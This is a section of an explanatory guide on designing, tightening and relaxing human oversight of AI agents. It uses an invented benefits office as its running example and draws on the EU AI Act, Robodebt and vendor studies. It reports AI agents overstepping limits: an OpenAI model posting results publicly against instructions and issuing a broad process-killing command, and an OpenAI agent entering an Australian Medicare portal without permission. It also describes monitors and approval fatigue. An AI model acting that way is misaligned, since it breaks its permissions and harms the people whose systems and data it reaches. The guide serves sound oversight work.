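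Kellogg and colleagues attribute such repetition to the kinds of remedy that investigators propose. Their data make this plausible but don't establish it, because the study covers one hospital and counts proposed remedies without checking whether staff carried them out or whether they worked. The ranking of remedies also rests partly on the judgment of front-line staff and safety scientists, whom the same group consulted in earlier work about which remedies were effective and lasting. Kellogg and colleagues say that no trials have tested root cause analysis or the remedies it produces.

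The benefits office can still use the ranking to question the kinds of changes it usually proposes. In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) rated recommendations from two years of investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals as strong, medium or weak. The office could rate each proposal the same way before accepting it, and require a written reason when every proposal for a serious incident is weak.

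### Adding an approval after every incident

A version of the ranking that the US National Patient Safety Foundation published in 2015 lists double checks among the weaker actions, alongside warnings, new policies and training. The forged letter, for example, got through an approval that was already in place. A manager may still be tempted to add another approval after an incident, because it is quick to introduce and easy to explain to the public.

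Approvals also accumulate. Suppose the office responds to each incident by adding a confirmation box to each of its 400 daily drafts, and each box takes 10 seconds to consider. One box adds 67 minutes of review a day. After two incidents, the reviewers need 733 minutes a day but have only 720. A box about bank details would also be irrelevant to 392 of the drafts.

Research on medical software suggests that the more reminders people receive, the less likely they are to act on each one. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City responded to about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders a typical clinician received were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians were 30% less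 likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats.

If the first of these associations were causal, adding reminders could reduce the total number accepted. Suppose clinicians see three reminders per visit and accept 20% of them, an average of 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate would fall to 14%, and they would accept an average of 0.56.

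The study is weaker evidence about attention than this suggests. Ancker and colleagues measured whether clinicians accepted reminders, and a doctor may read a reminder carefully and have a good reason to dismiss it. The study was also observational, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways. The researchers found no effect of the number of patients or visits, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not show the steady decline one would expect if clinicians simply got used to them. The results therefore count against repeated and uninformative prompts more than against prompts in general.

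Other research supports that distinction. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that examined alerts, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4. Some staff ignored frequent false alarms or switched them off. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that arrived at a bad moment, such as when they had just opened a patient's record to do something else.

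A doctor who ignores one of these alerts usually just carries on, whereas a reviewer who stops paying attention to approval requests clicks "approve" and lets the action go ahead. An uninformative approval could therefore do more harm than an uninformative alert, because it also leaves a record that someone checked.

An extra approval is still a reasonable choice when it applies to few cases and gives the reviewer a fact she did not have. The call about bank details meets both conditions. An extra approval can also help temporarily while engineers work on a better remedy. The office might require approval of every record change for two weeks, with an end date in the rule so that the requirement does not become permanent by default.

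### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case in which the company changed its oversight after incidents instead of asking people to approve more actions. OpenAI had given its own staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work on difficult problems by itself for very long periods. The model then took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not covered. In one case, it published results on a public website although its instructions were to post them only on the workplace messaging service Slack.

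OpenAI paused internal use of the model. By its account, its existing controls judged actions one at a time, and a series of steps could each look acceptable while leading to a result that nobody would have approved. The company made four changes before restoring access:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
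- It added a monitoring system that examines the whole course of a session. The system can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

The new monitoring gives people information that no single approval request contained, and the pause lets them intervene before the task is finished. They also get fewer requests than if they had to approve every step, although OpenAI says it deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

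OpenAI tested the changes by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited internal access, and reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

All of this is OpenAI's own account. The company does not state how many tasks it repeated or what share of the unwanted actions the safeguards caught, and it acknowledges that the model does not necessarily attempt the same action twice. Its idea of low severity is also open to question, since one of its examples is a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using if the command had not timed out. Judged by what could have happened, this was a near miss in which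 luck prevented the harm.

### Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. Article 72 requires them to monitor each system after sale, throughout its lifetime and according to a written plan, and to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines this post-market monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from the use of systems to identify any immediate need for corrective or preventive action (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). Deployers may supply some of the data, so a city's record of corrected drafts could become part of the provider's evidence.

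Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator, of the country where they occurred. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
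- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. Article 73, as adopted in 2024, also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

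| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that rushed to repair the faulty screen could break this rule and lose evidence. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

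Both articles concern high-risk systems. The chapter containing them generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. In practice, the duties should start on those later dates, because it is hard to see which systems a provider would have to report on before then.

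The forged letter might not count as a serious incident, even if the agent were high-risk. A loss of €640 may not be serious harm to property in the legal sense, though the unauthorised change to a resident's record might breach obligations that protect her data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, sets an earlier deadline. An organisation has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The office should therefore consult its data protection officer on the day it discovers the forgery.

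### The Australian Medicare portal

A reporting deadline that starts when somebody becomes aware of an incident does not limit how long it takes to notice one. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the first notification came 84 days after the event.

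| Event in 2026 | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 18 June | – |
| OpenAI discovers the incident in its records | 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 30 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 1 |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 4 |
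| The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies learn of it | 19 September | 4 |

The first two dates come from TechRadar. In Australian time, the agent entered the portal early on 19 June, and Information Age reports that OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August. The last date follows from Information Age's report that those offices learned of the incident nine days after the email.

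OpenAI and the Australian government apparently did not know for 54 days that an OpenAI agent had hacked a Medicare web portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the incident in a review of its past records, which it began after it had mistakenly attacked other platforms, including the software site Hugging Face, in July. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of its new safeguards, but that statement concerned a particular model, which these reports do not link to the Medicare case. The case still shows that a company's statement that it has observed no incidents can be weak evidence if nobody has searched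 the records.

OpenAI then knew about the incident for 30 days before the agency did. A 15-day limit like the one in the AI Act would have required notification by 26 August, halving the delay. The notice clauses that customers negotiate with suppliers would not have helped, because the agent's contact with the portal did not depend on any contract between OpenAI and the agency.

The remaining delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. The email described the weakness and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but nobody read it for almost 36 hours, so during that time the information did not reach anyone with the authority to act on it. Albanese criticised both the delay and the choice of a public mailbox.

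The account of what the agent saw relies partly on OpenAI. The company says its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and that the information it saw included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Ministers also described the impact as minor, while a forensic investigation was still under way. The minister responsible for government services asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform, a remedy near the top of the safety ranking.

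On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes this recommendation but overstates it in the headline. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government did not publish the review's findings, so other organisations can't learn which delay mattered most.

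### Other organisations' incidents

An organisation can learn from an incident elsewhere by treating it as its own near miss. Staff ask whether their system could do the same thing and which part of their requirement would stop it. If they can't name such a part, they reassess the requirement as they would after an internal change. The benefits office might examine five outside incidents every three months, choosing those where the system has similar permissions to its own or the people affected resemble its residents.

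Public databases are a good place to find such cases. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare case with a short description based on six reports. The case shows that an agent doing ordinary research may enter a system it has no permission to use, a risk that an office that only checks replies might never have considered.

Databases are much less useful for estimating how often incidents happen. They depend largely on what journalists and volunteers report, so they leave out most near misses and anything an organisation keeps to itself. The database dates the Medicare case to 18 June, but the public did not hear of it until late September, so a search in August would have found nothing. There is also no count of the systems that worked without trouble, so if a database held 50 incidents with chatbots and 5 with hiring software, chatbots could be more dangerous,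 or there could just be far more of them.

The entries also seldom contain what an investigator most needs, such as what the reviewer's screen showed, how much time she had, or whether she could have stopped the action. They can help the office decide which failure to look for, but they rarely show which remedy works, so the office has to find that out with its own tests. After reading about the Medicare case, it could send a fictional warning to its published contact address on a Friday afternoon and measure how long the warning takes to reach someone who can stop the agent.

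## Introducing, relaxing and withdrawing oversight requirements

A rule introduced after an audit or an incident may be better on paper but still fail in daily work. The new check may take longer than expected, or reviewers may concentrate on it and neglect an old one. A trial on a small part of the work can reveal these problems before they do much harm. Reducing or ending a check also calls for a trial, and for stronger evidence than adding one, because fewer people will then be looking for the errors that would show the decision was wrong.

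### Introducing a revised requirement

Suppose reviewers at the invented benefits office keep missing drafts based on outdated guidance. Under a new rule, they must open every source that a draft cites and confirm its date. The office introduces the rule in these steps:

1. It writes down what counts as success. Reviewers must catch at least 15 of 20 seeded drafts with an outdated source, catch other errors as often as before, and finish each day's drafts.
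2. It writes down what will end the trial early, such as unread drafts two days in a row, and what happens then. Going back to the old rule would bring back the gap, so staff would write replies about income limits themselves until the office had a better rule.
3. Both reviewers practise on 20 old drafts and learn why the rule has changed.
4. For two weeks, they apply the new rule to 50 randomly chosen drafts a day and the old rule to the other 350.
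5. The office compares the results with the conditions it set, and then adopts, changes or drops the rule.
6. It gives the adopted version a number and a start date, and the software records the version beside each decision. Staff remove the old checklists the same day.
7. It repeats the seeded test after one month and after three, since people may work more carefully during a trial than they do later.

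Suppose the new check adds half a minute per draft. The reviewers can easily fit in 25 extra minutes for the 50 trial drafts, but checking all 400 would take 200 extra minutes. That would bring the day's work to 800 minutes, and the reviewers have only 720. The office therefore limits the check to the 80 or so drafts a day that quote an amount or an income limit, which brings the total to 640 minutes, or 89% of the reviewers' time. Without a trial, the office might have discovered the problem only through a backlog, or missed it because reviewers had started ticking the box without opening the source.

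An urgent fix to oversight cannot wait two weeks. After the forged letter, the office would require a phone call for every change of bank details from the first day, and use the following weeks to settle details such as how often to call back. By contrast, when the office relaxes a requirement, it keeps the old check in force at first while staff record what would have happened without it.

### When an organisation may reduce its checks

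An organisation relaxes an oversight requirement when people check less of the agent's work or check it later, and withdraws it when they stop checking. Before relaxing a requirement, it needs evidence about the task, population and model that the change will affect. Results from benefits drafts do not cover housing drafts, and results from spring do not cover a model installed in summer. The evidence also has to concern the agent's work before anyone corrects it, because uncorrected work will reach people after the change. An override rate of 2% does not show that this work is good, since careless reviewers can also produce a low rate.

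Such evidence goes out of date quickly. According to McKinsey's guide *Where AI agents pay off*, companies often need to adjust agents every couple of days as models and business requirements change. Before relaxing oversight, an organisation therefore has to decide which adjustments would cancel the relaxation. It also needs a reversible trial, a sample that people keep reading afterwards, and a mechanism that restores the old rule after a defined change or failure.

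Withdrawing a check makes sense when the agent no longer has the permission that made the check necessary, or when another check catches the same errors. The office can test whether another check catches them by planting errors in a copy of the system with the first check switched off. A low number of interventions is a poor reason by itself to withdraw a check. Pan, writing in The Business Times, notes that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene there. A check may also prevent errors that never appear in its record. For example, a clerk who knows that a colleague reads every new supplier's details is less likely to invent a supplier.

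### Routine drafts at the benefits office

Suppose 160 of the office's 400 daily drafts are routine. They explain which form to use, where to send it or when the office is open, and contain no amount, deadline or statement about eligibility. Reviewers spend one minute on each, and the other 240 drafts take the remaining 440 minutes. A manager proposes sending routine replies without approval and having reviewers read a random 32 of them afterwards. This would save 128 minutes a day, worth about €75 at €35 an hour, and lower the reviewers' load from 83% to 66%.

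For 20 working days, a specialist reads 30 routine drafts a day exactly as the agent wrote them. If she finds no serious errors in the 600 drafts, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 0.5%. At 160 drafts a day, that could still mean 0.8 serious errors daily, of which reviewers who catch 80% would have stopped 0.64. In this unfavourable case, the change pays only if an average serious error does less than €75 ÷ 0.64, or about €117, of harm. A resident who fills in the wrong form probably loses less than that, but one whose urgent message the software mistook for a routine question could lose much more. The specialist therefore has to compare each draft with the original message and also check that the software sorted the message correctly.

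| Stage | Routine replies sent without approval | What people read | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | All 160 before sending, and 30 uncorrected drafts a day a second time | No serious error in 600 drafts |
| Trial | 40 a day, chosen at random | Those 40 on the same day, and the other 120 before sending | No serious error in 800 replies |
| Wider use | 160 a day | A random 32 a day afterwards | Review after six months |

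The trial saves no time, because people still read everything. It is meant to show whether sending without approval causes problems that the preparation could not reveal, such as replies that cross with a resident's second message. If the 800 trial replies also contain no serious error, the probable limit falls to about 0.2%, and the break-even harm rises to about €270.

The software goes back to approval for all routine drafts if any of these things happens:

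- Staff find a serious error in a reply that went out without approval.
- A week's sample of 160 replies contains six or more minor errors.
- Someone changes the model, its instructions, its permissions or the guidance on these topics.
- Nobody has read the daily sample for two working days.

If 1% of replies normally contain a minor error, a weekly sample would include six or more such replies by chance less than once in 150 weeks. If the rate rises to 5%, the first weekly sample has about a four-in-five chance of including at least six. The last condition matters because the relaxation depends on sampling, which is the easiest task to postpone in a busy week. The software makes the switch so that a manager with a backlog does not have to choose between following the rule and clearing the backlog.

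The office can return to the old rule only if it still has enough staff. Under the relaxed rule, reviewers need 472 minutes a day. If a manager then cuts their combined hours from 12 to 10 a day, reviewing fills only 79% of their time, but going back to approving everything would take all 600 minutes. The office should keep the saved time free during the trial. If it later uses that time for other work, it needs another fallback, such as stopping the agent's routine replies and having other staff write them.

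### The cost of checks that never expire

It is sensible to tighten oversight quickly and relax it slowly. One forged letter can prove that a check is missing, but hundreds of sound cases only make it likely that a check is unnecessary. Tightening too late may also harm a resident permanently, while relaxing too late usually wastes staff time.

Over the years, this cautious policy can use up the time needed for careful review. Suppose the office adds four checks a year, each taking 20 minutes a day in total, and removes one. The reviewers' daily work grows by 60 minutes each year, so their 120 spare minutes are gone after two years. The office can slow this growth by recording, for each check, which error it should stop, how many minutes it takes and when somebody must next justify it. It could also replace an older check with a new one that covers the same error.

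Managers who argue for fewer checks may cite the McKinsey figure, repeated by Pan, that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI customer-service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text that model suppliers charge for, make up another 20% to 25%. Both percentages exclude fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so they are not shares of the total cost. McKinsey does not say how many banks the figure comes from or how it measured their costs.

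Another example in the guide roughly shows the difference this makes. Signing up 2,500 new customers a year with a conversational agent costs $10,000 to $15,000. Doubling the number adds about $5,000, so the variable cost of the first 2,500 is also about $5,000. If human oversight made up 70% to 75% of that, it would cost about $3,600, or less than 30% of a total of $12,500.

Automation can save a lot of money even with substantial human oversight. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams oversee the agents, yet the cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. McKinsey expects risk and subject experts to review 10% to 20% of the agents' runs in this kind of work. To limit oversight costs, it mainly advises redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. The benefits office would follow that advice by showing the reviewer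 the source and its date on one screen, which saves time without removing the check.

### Relaxation that nobody decided

People can also relax a requirement without anyone proposing the change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, change their supervision as they gain experience. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (periods from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

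Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent as it works. New users approve each step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, experienced users may also have learned when to intervene. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action, though it sells agents and so has a commercial interest in that position.

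These numbers can also be read less favourably. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps alone. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because users wanted to take the next step themselves. The study does not report how many harmful errors either group caught. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who stopped using it earlier.

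Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is unusually easy to test before release. There is no comparable test for a benefits reply. On Anthropic's general service for developers, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks also carry more risk, people are supervising the riskiest tasks least.

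Six months later, the company published evidence that many approvals had become a formality. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The company also paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

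In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscriptions, while large organisations could still choose. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. This relaxes oversight in stages and reverses the change automatically, but it restores the method that caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the tests. A user who has just seen three blocked actions may pay closer attention than the testers did, though the study did not measure this. The tests were Anthropic's own, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

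A supplier can also relax a customer's oversight by changing a default setting. Under the new default, a small team that relied on approval requests but had never set that option explicitly would have had new sessions run without them. An organisation that requires prior approval should therefore lock the setting where the software allows it.

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives an influential explanation of why such changes tend to go in one direction. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pictured work as bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers press for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and staff look for easier ways of working to avoid an unacceptable workload. Both pressures push work towards unsafe performance. Campaigns for a safety culture push the other way, but people keep trying small variations in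 how they work, and the ones that save time or effort tend to last.

Rasmussen's cases include the ferry that capsized off Zeebrügge in Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people. Staff in different parts of the shipping company had made separate decisions about loads, passenger numbers, schedules and the transfer of the ship to that port. Each tried to cut costs in their own area, and none could see how far the ship's safety already depended on the others' decisions. Rasmussen argued that court reports on this and other disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, showed organisations drifting towards an accident under cost pressure rather than a coincidence of independent errors.

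At the benefits office, faster reading suits both the manager, who wants a shorter queue, and the reviewer, who wants a bearable day. If the time spent reviewing each draft falls by 2% a month, nobody will notice the monthly change, but after a year the time will have fallen from 1.5 minutes to less than 1.2 under the same written rule.

Rasmussen reasoned from disasters, which leaves out organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves, so his account cannot show how often drift ends in an accident. He also observed that people practically never follow work rules to the letter, and that breaking them can be reasonable given the workload. A skipped step may therefore mean that the rule is bad. Every few months, the office could ask reviewers which steps they skip and compare their answers with the time they spent on each draft and the sources they opened. It could then either restore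 each skipped step or test whether the step is needed.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services deliberately reduced human checking while greatly increasing the number of automated decisions. Its programme, commonly known as Robodebt, compared benefit recipients' reported income with tax records and demanded repayment of supposed overpayments. It used fixed rules, not machine learning. Before Robodebt, the department reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw's (2023) account of the later public inquiry. The department chose the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and a compliance officer looked for an explanation in each.

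The programme started as a pilot in early 2015, according to Services Australia, which now handles these payments. The department introduced an online platform in September 2016. By Christmas, a limited release had grown to more than 20,000 notices a week, the legal magazine LSJ reports. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports the inquiry's finding that removing people from the process allowed the department to make as many interventions in a week as it had usually made in a year. Keeping the old check at that pace would have taken about 50 times as many officers. Checking had probably become more necessary too, because the department could no longer limit itself to the strongest cases.

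The method of calculation was a separate failure. The system divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she receives benefits. Her yearly income is A$13,000, so the system assumes she earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits and finds a debt that does not exist. Information Age reports that raising debts in this way broke social security law and that 526,000 people received debt notices. Prime Minister Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), as calling the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

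Better oversight would not have made the method lawful. An officer who checked only whether 13,000 ÷ 26 equals 500 would have approved the woman's debt. Even with a lawful method, a faulty tax record could have led to a demand for money from the wrong person if nobody checked it. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, a lawyer says the report's message is basically that there should have been a human in the loop. That covers only half of the problem, because an officer who asked for payslips could have found that the woman's debt was false, but somebody with more authority had to stop the calculation itself.

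In 2014, an assistant director in the department raised reservations about a proposal going ahead without testing, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). In January and February 2015, the Department of Social Services warned that the plan needed a change in the law, according to LSJ. Neither warning stopped the programme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the government faced heavy public criticism from late 2016 but continued until November 2019, when it stopped raising debts solely on the basis of averaged income. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government counted 681,292 reviews in a single phase that began in early 2017. A reversal condition, such as a limit on the share of debts that were overturned when people challenged them, could have brought back manual checks before that phase.

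The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made several recommendations that apply to reducing checks. It wanted agencies to document the assumptions behind expected savings, so that the finance department could test them, and to set up a process for answering concerns from front-line staff. It also told the agency to remove any feature that automatically removes a marker of vulnerability from a person's file after a set time. Staff should contact the person first, and remove the marker only if there is evidence that the vulnerability has ended. The benefits office can treat its protective checks the same way. When a check reaches its review date, somebody has to decide whether to keep it, and it continues until they do.

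### Who proposes, approves and vetoes a change

Anyone who knows the work, including reviewers, should be able to propose a change to oversight requirements. The person who approves it should be answerable for any harm it causes. FMSB (2026), an industry body that sets standards for financial markets, held discussions with finance practitioners and recommends that the decision-makers closest to the source of a risk should own it, with expert challenge from a separate risk team. It also finds that problems can persist or return when several teams share responsibility and nobody has all of it.

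The head of the benefits office is close to the risk, but she also gains from a shorter queue and a smaller wage bill. Someone outside her chain of command therefore needs a veto over reductions in oversight. Banking offers models of this independence. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, says in its guidance that a chief risk officer should answer to the firm's governing body and be fully independent of its business units. The BIS, which publishes the international Basel standards for banks, likewise defines risk management, compliance and internal audit as functions with a responsibility independent of management. The conflict of interest is similar here, although neither was writing about approval steps for AI agents.

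The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report of October 2026, examines a fuller division of work. It interprets a commitment in the EU's code for general-purpose AI under which providers must allocate four responsibilities for managing systemic risk. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. A version for the benefits office might look like this:

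| Responsibility | Person at the city | Part in a decision to reduce checks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ownership | Head of the benefits office | Approves or rejects the proposal and answers for the result |
| Risk support and monitoring | City risk officer | Chooses the tests, reads the results and may veto the change |
| Risk assurance | Internal auditor | Checks later whether the tests were sound and staff followed the rule |
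| Risk oversight | City chief executive | Settles disputes over a veto and provides the staff |

The code does not legally require the city to do any of this. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, explains that the code is not legally binding and that its safety chapter covers only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause very large-scale harm. The city only uses a product built on such a model, and its main concern is wrong replies and payments. The allocation of roles is still worth borrowing, because the European Commission's report links it to good practice in other safety-critical industries. A small office can combine some roles, as long as the person who gains from fewer checks does not also hold the veto.

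Tightening oversight should require less approval than relaxing it. Any reviewer may stop the agent, and the head of the office may add a check the same day. To remove a check, she needs the tests and the risk officer's agreement, and the existing rule applies while they disagree.

Some further rules help when managers gain from fewer checks. The proposal states how much money or time the change would save and whose budget benefits. The risk officer, who has no share in the saving, selects the test cases. The budget that benefits also covers the costs of later errors, such as repayments and staff time spent on complaints. If a manager's bonus or performance rating depends on the number of replies sent, it should also depend on the errors found in the sample.

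The risk officer also has an interest in keeping checks, because people may blame her for an error after a check is removed, but hardly anyone will blame her for a check that wastes two hours a day. She should therefore give written reasons for a veto, say what evidence would change her mind and set a date to reconsider. If she vetoes the plan for routine drafts because the sorting is unproven, she might ask for another 600 sorted messages, so that the manager knows what to collect.

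A supplier may also relax oversight, as happened with Claude Code's new default. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators should hold developers and other suppliers responsible according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented, while the regulated organisation that uses the system remains primarily responsible. On that view, the city cannot defend a harmful reply on the grounds that the supplier switched approval off. The risk officer's veto therefore has to cover settings that a supplier changes in an update.
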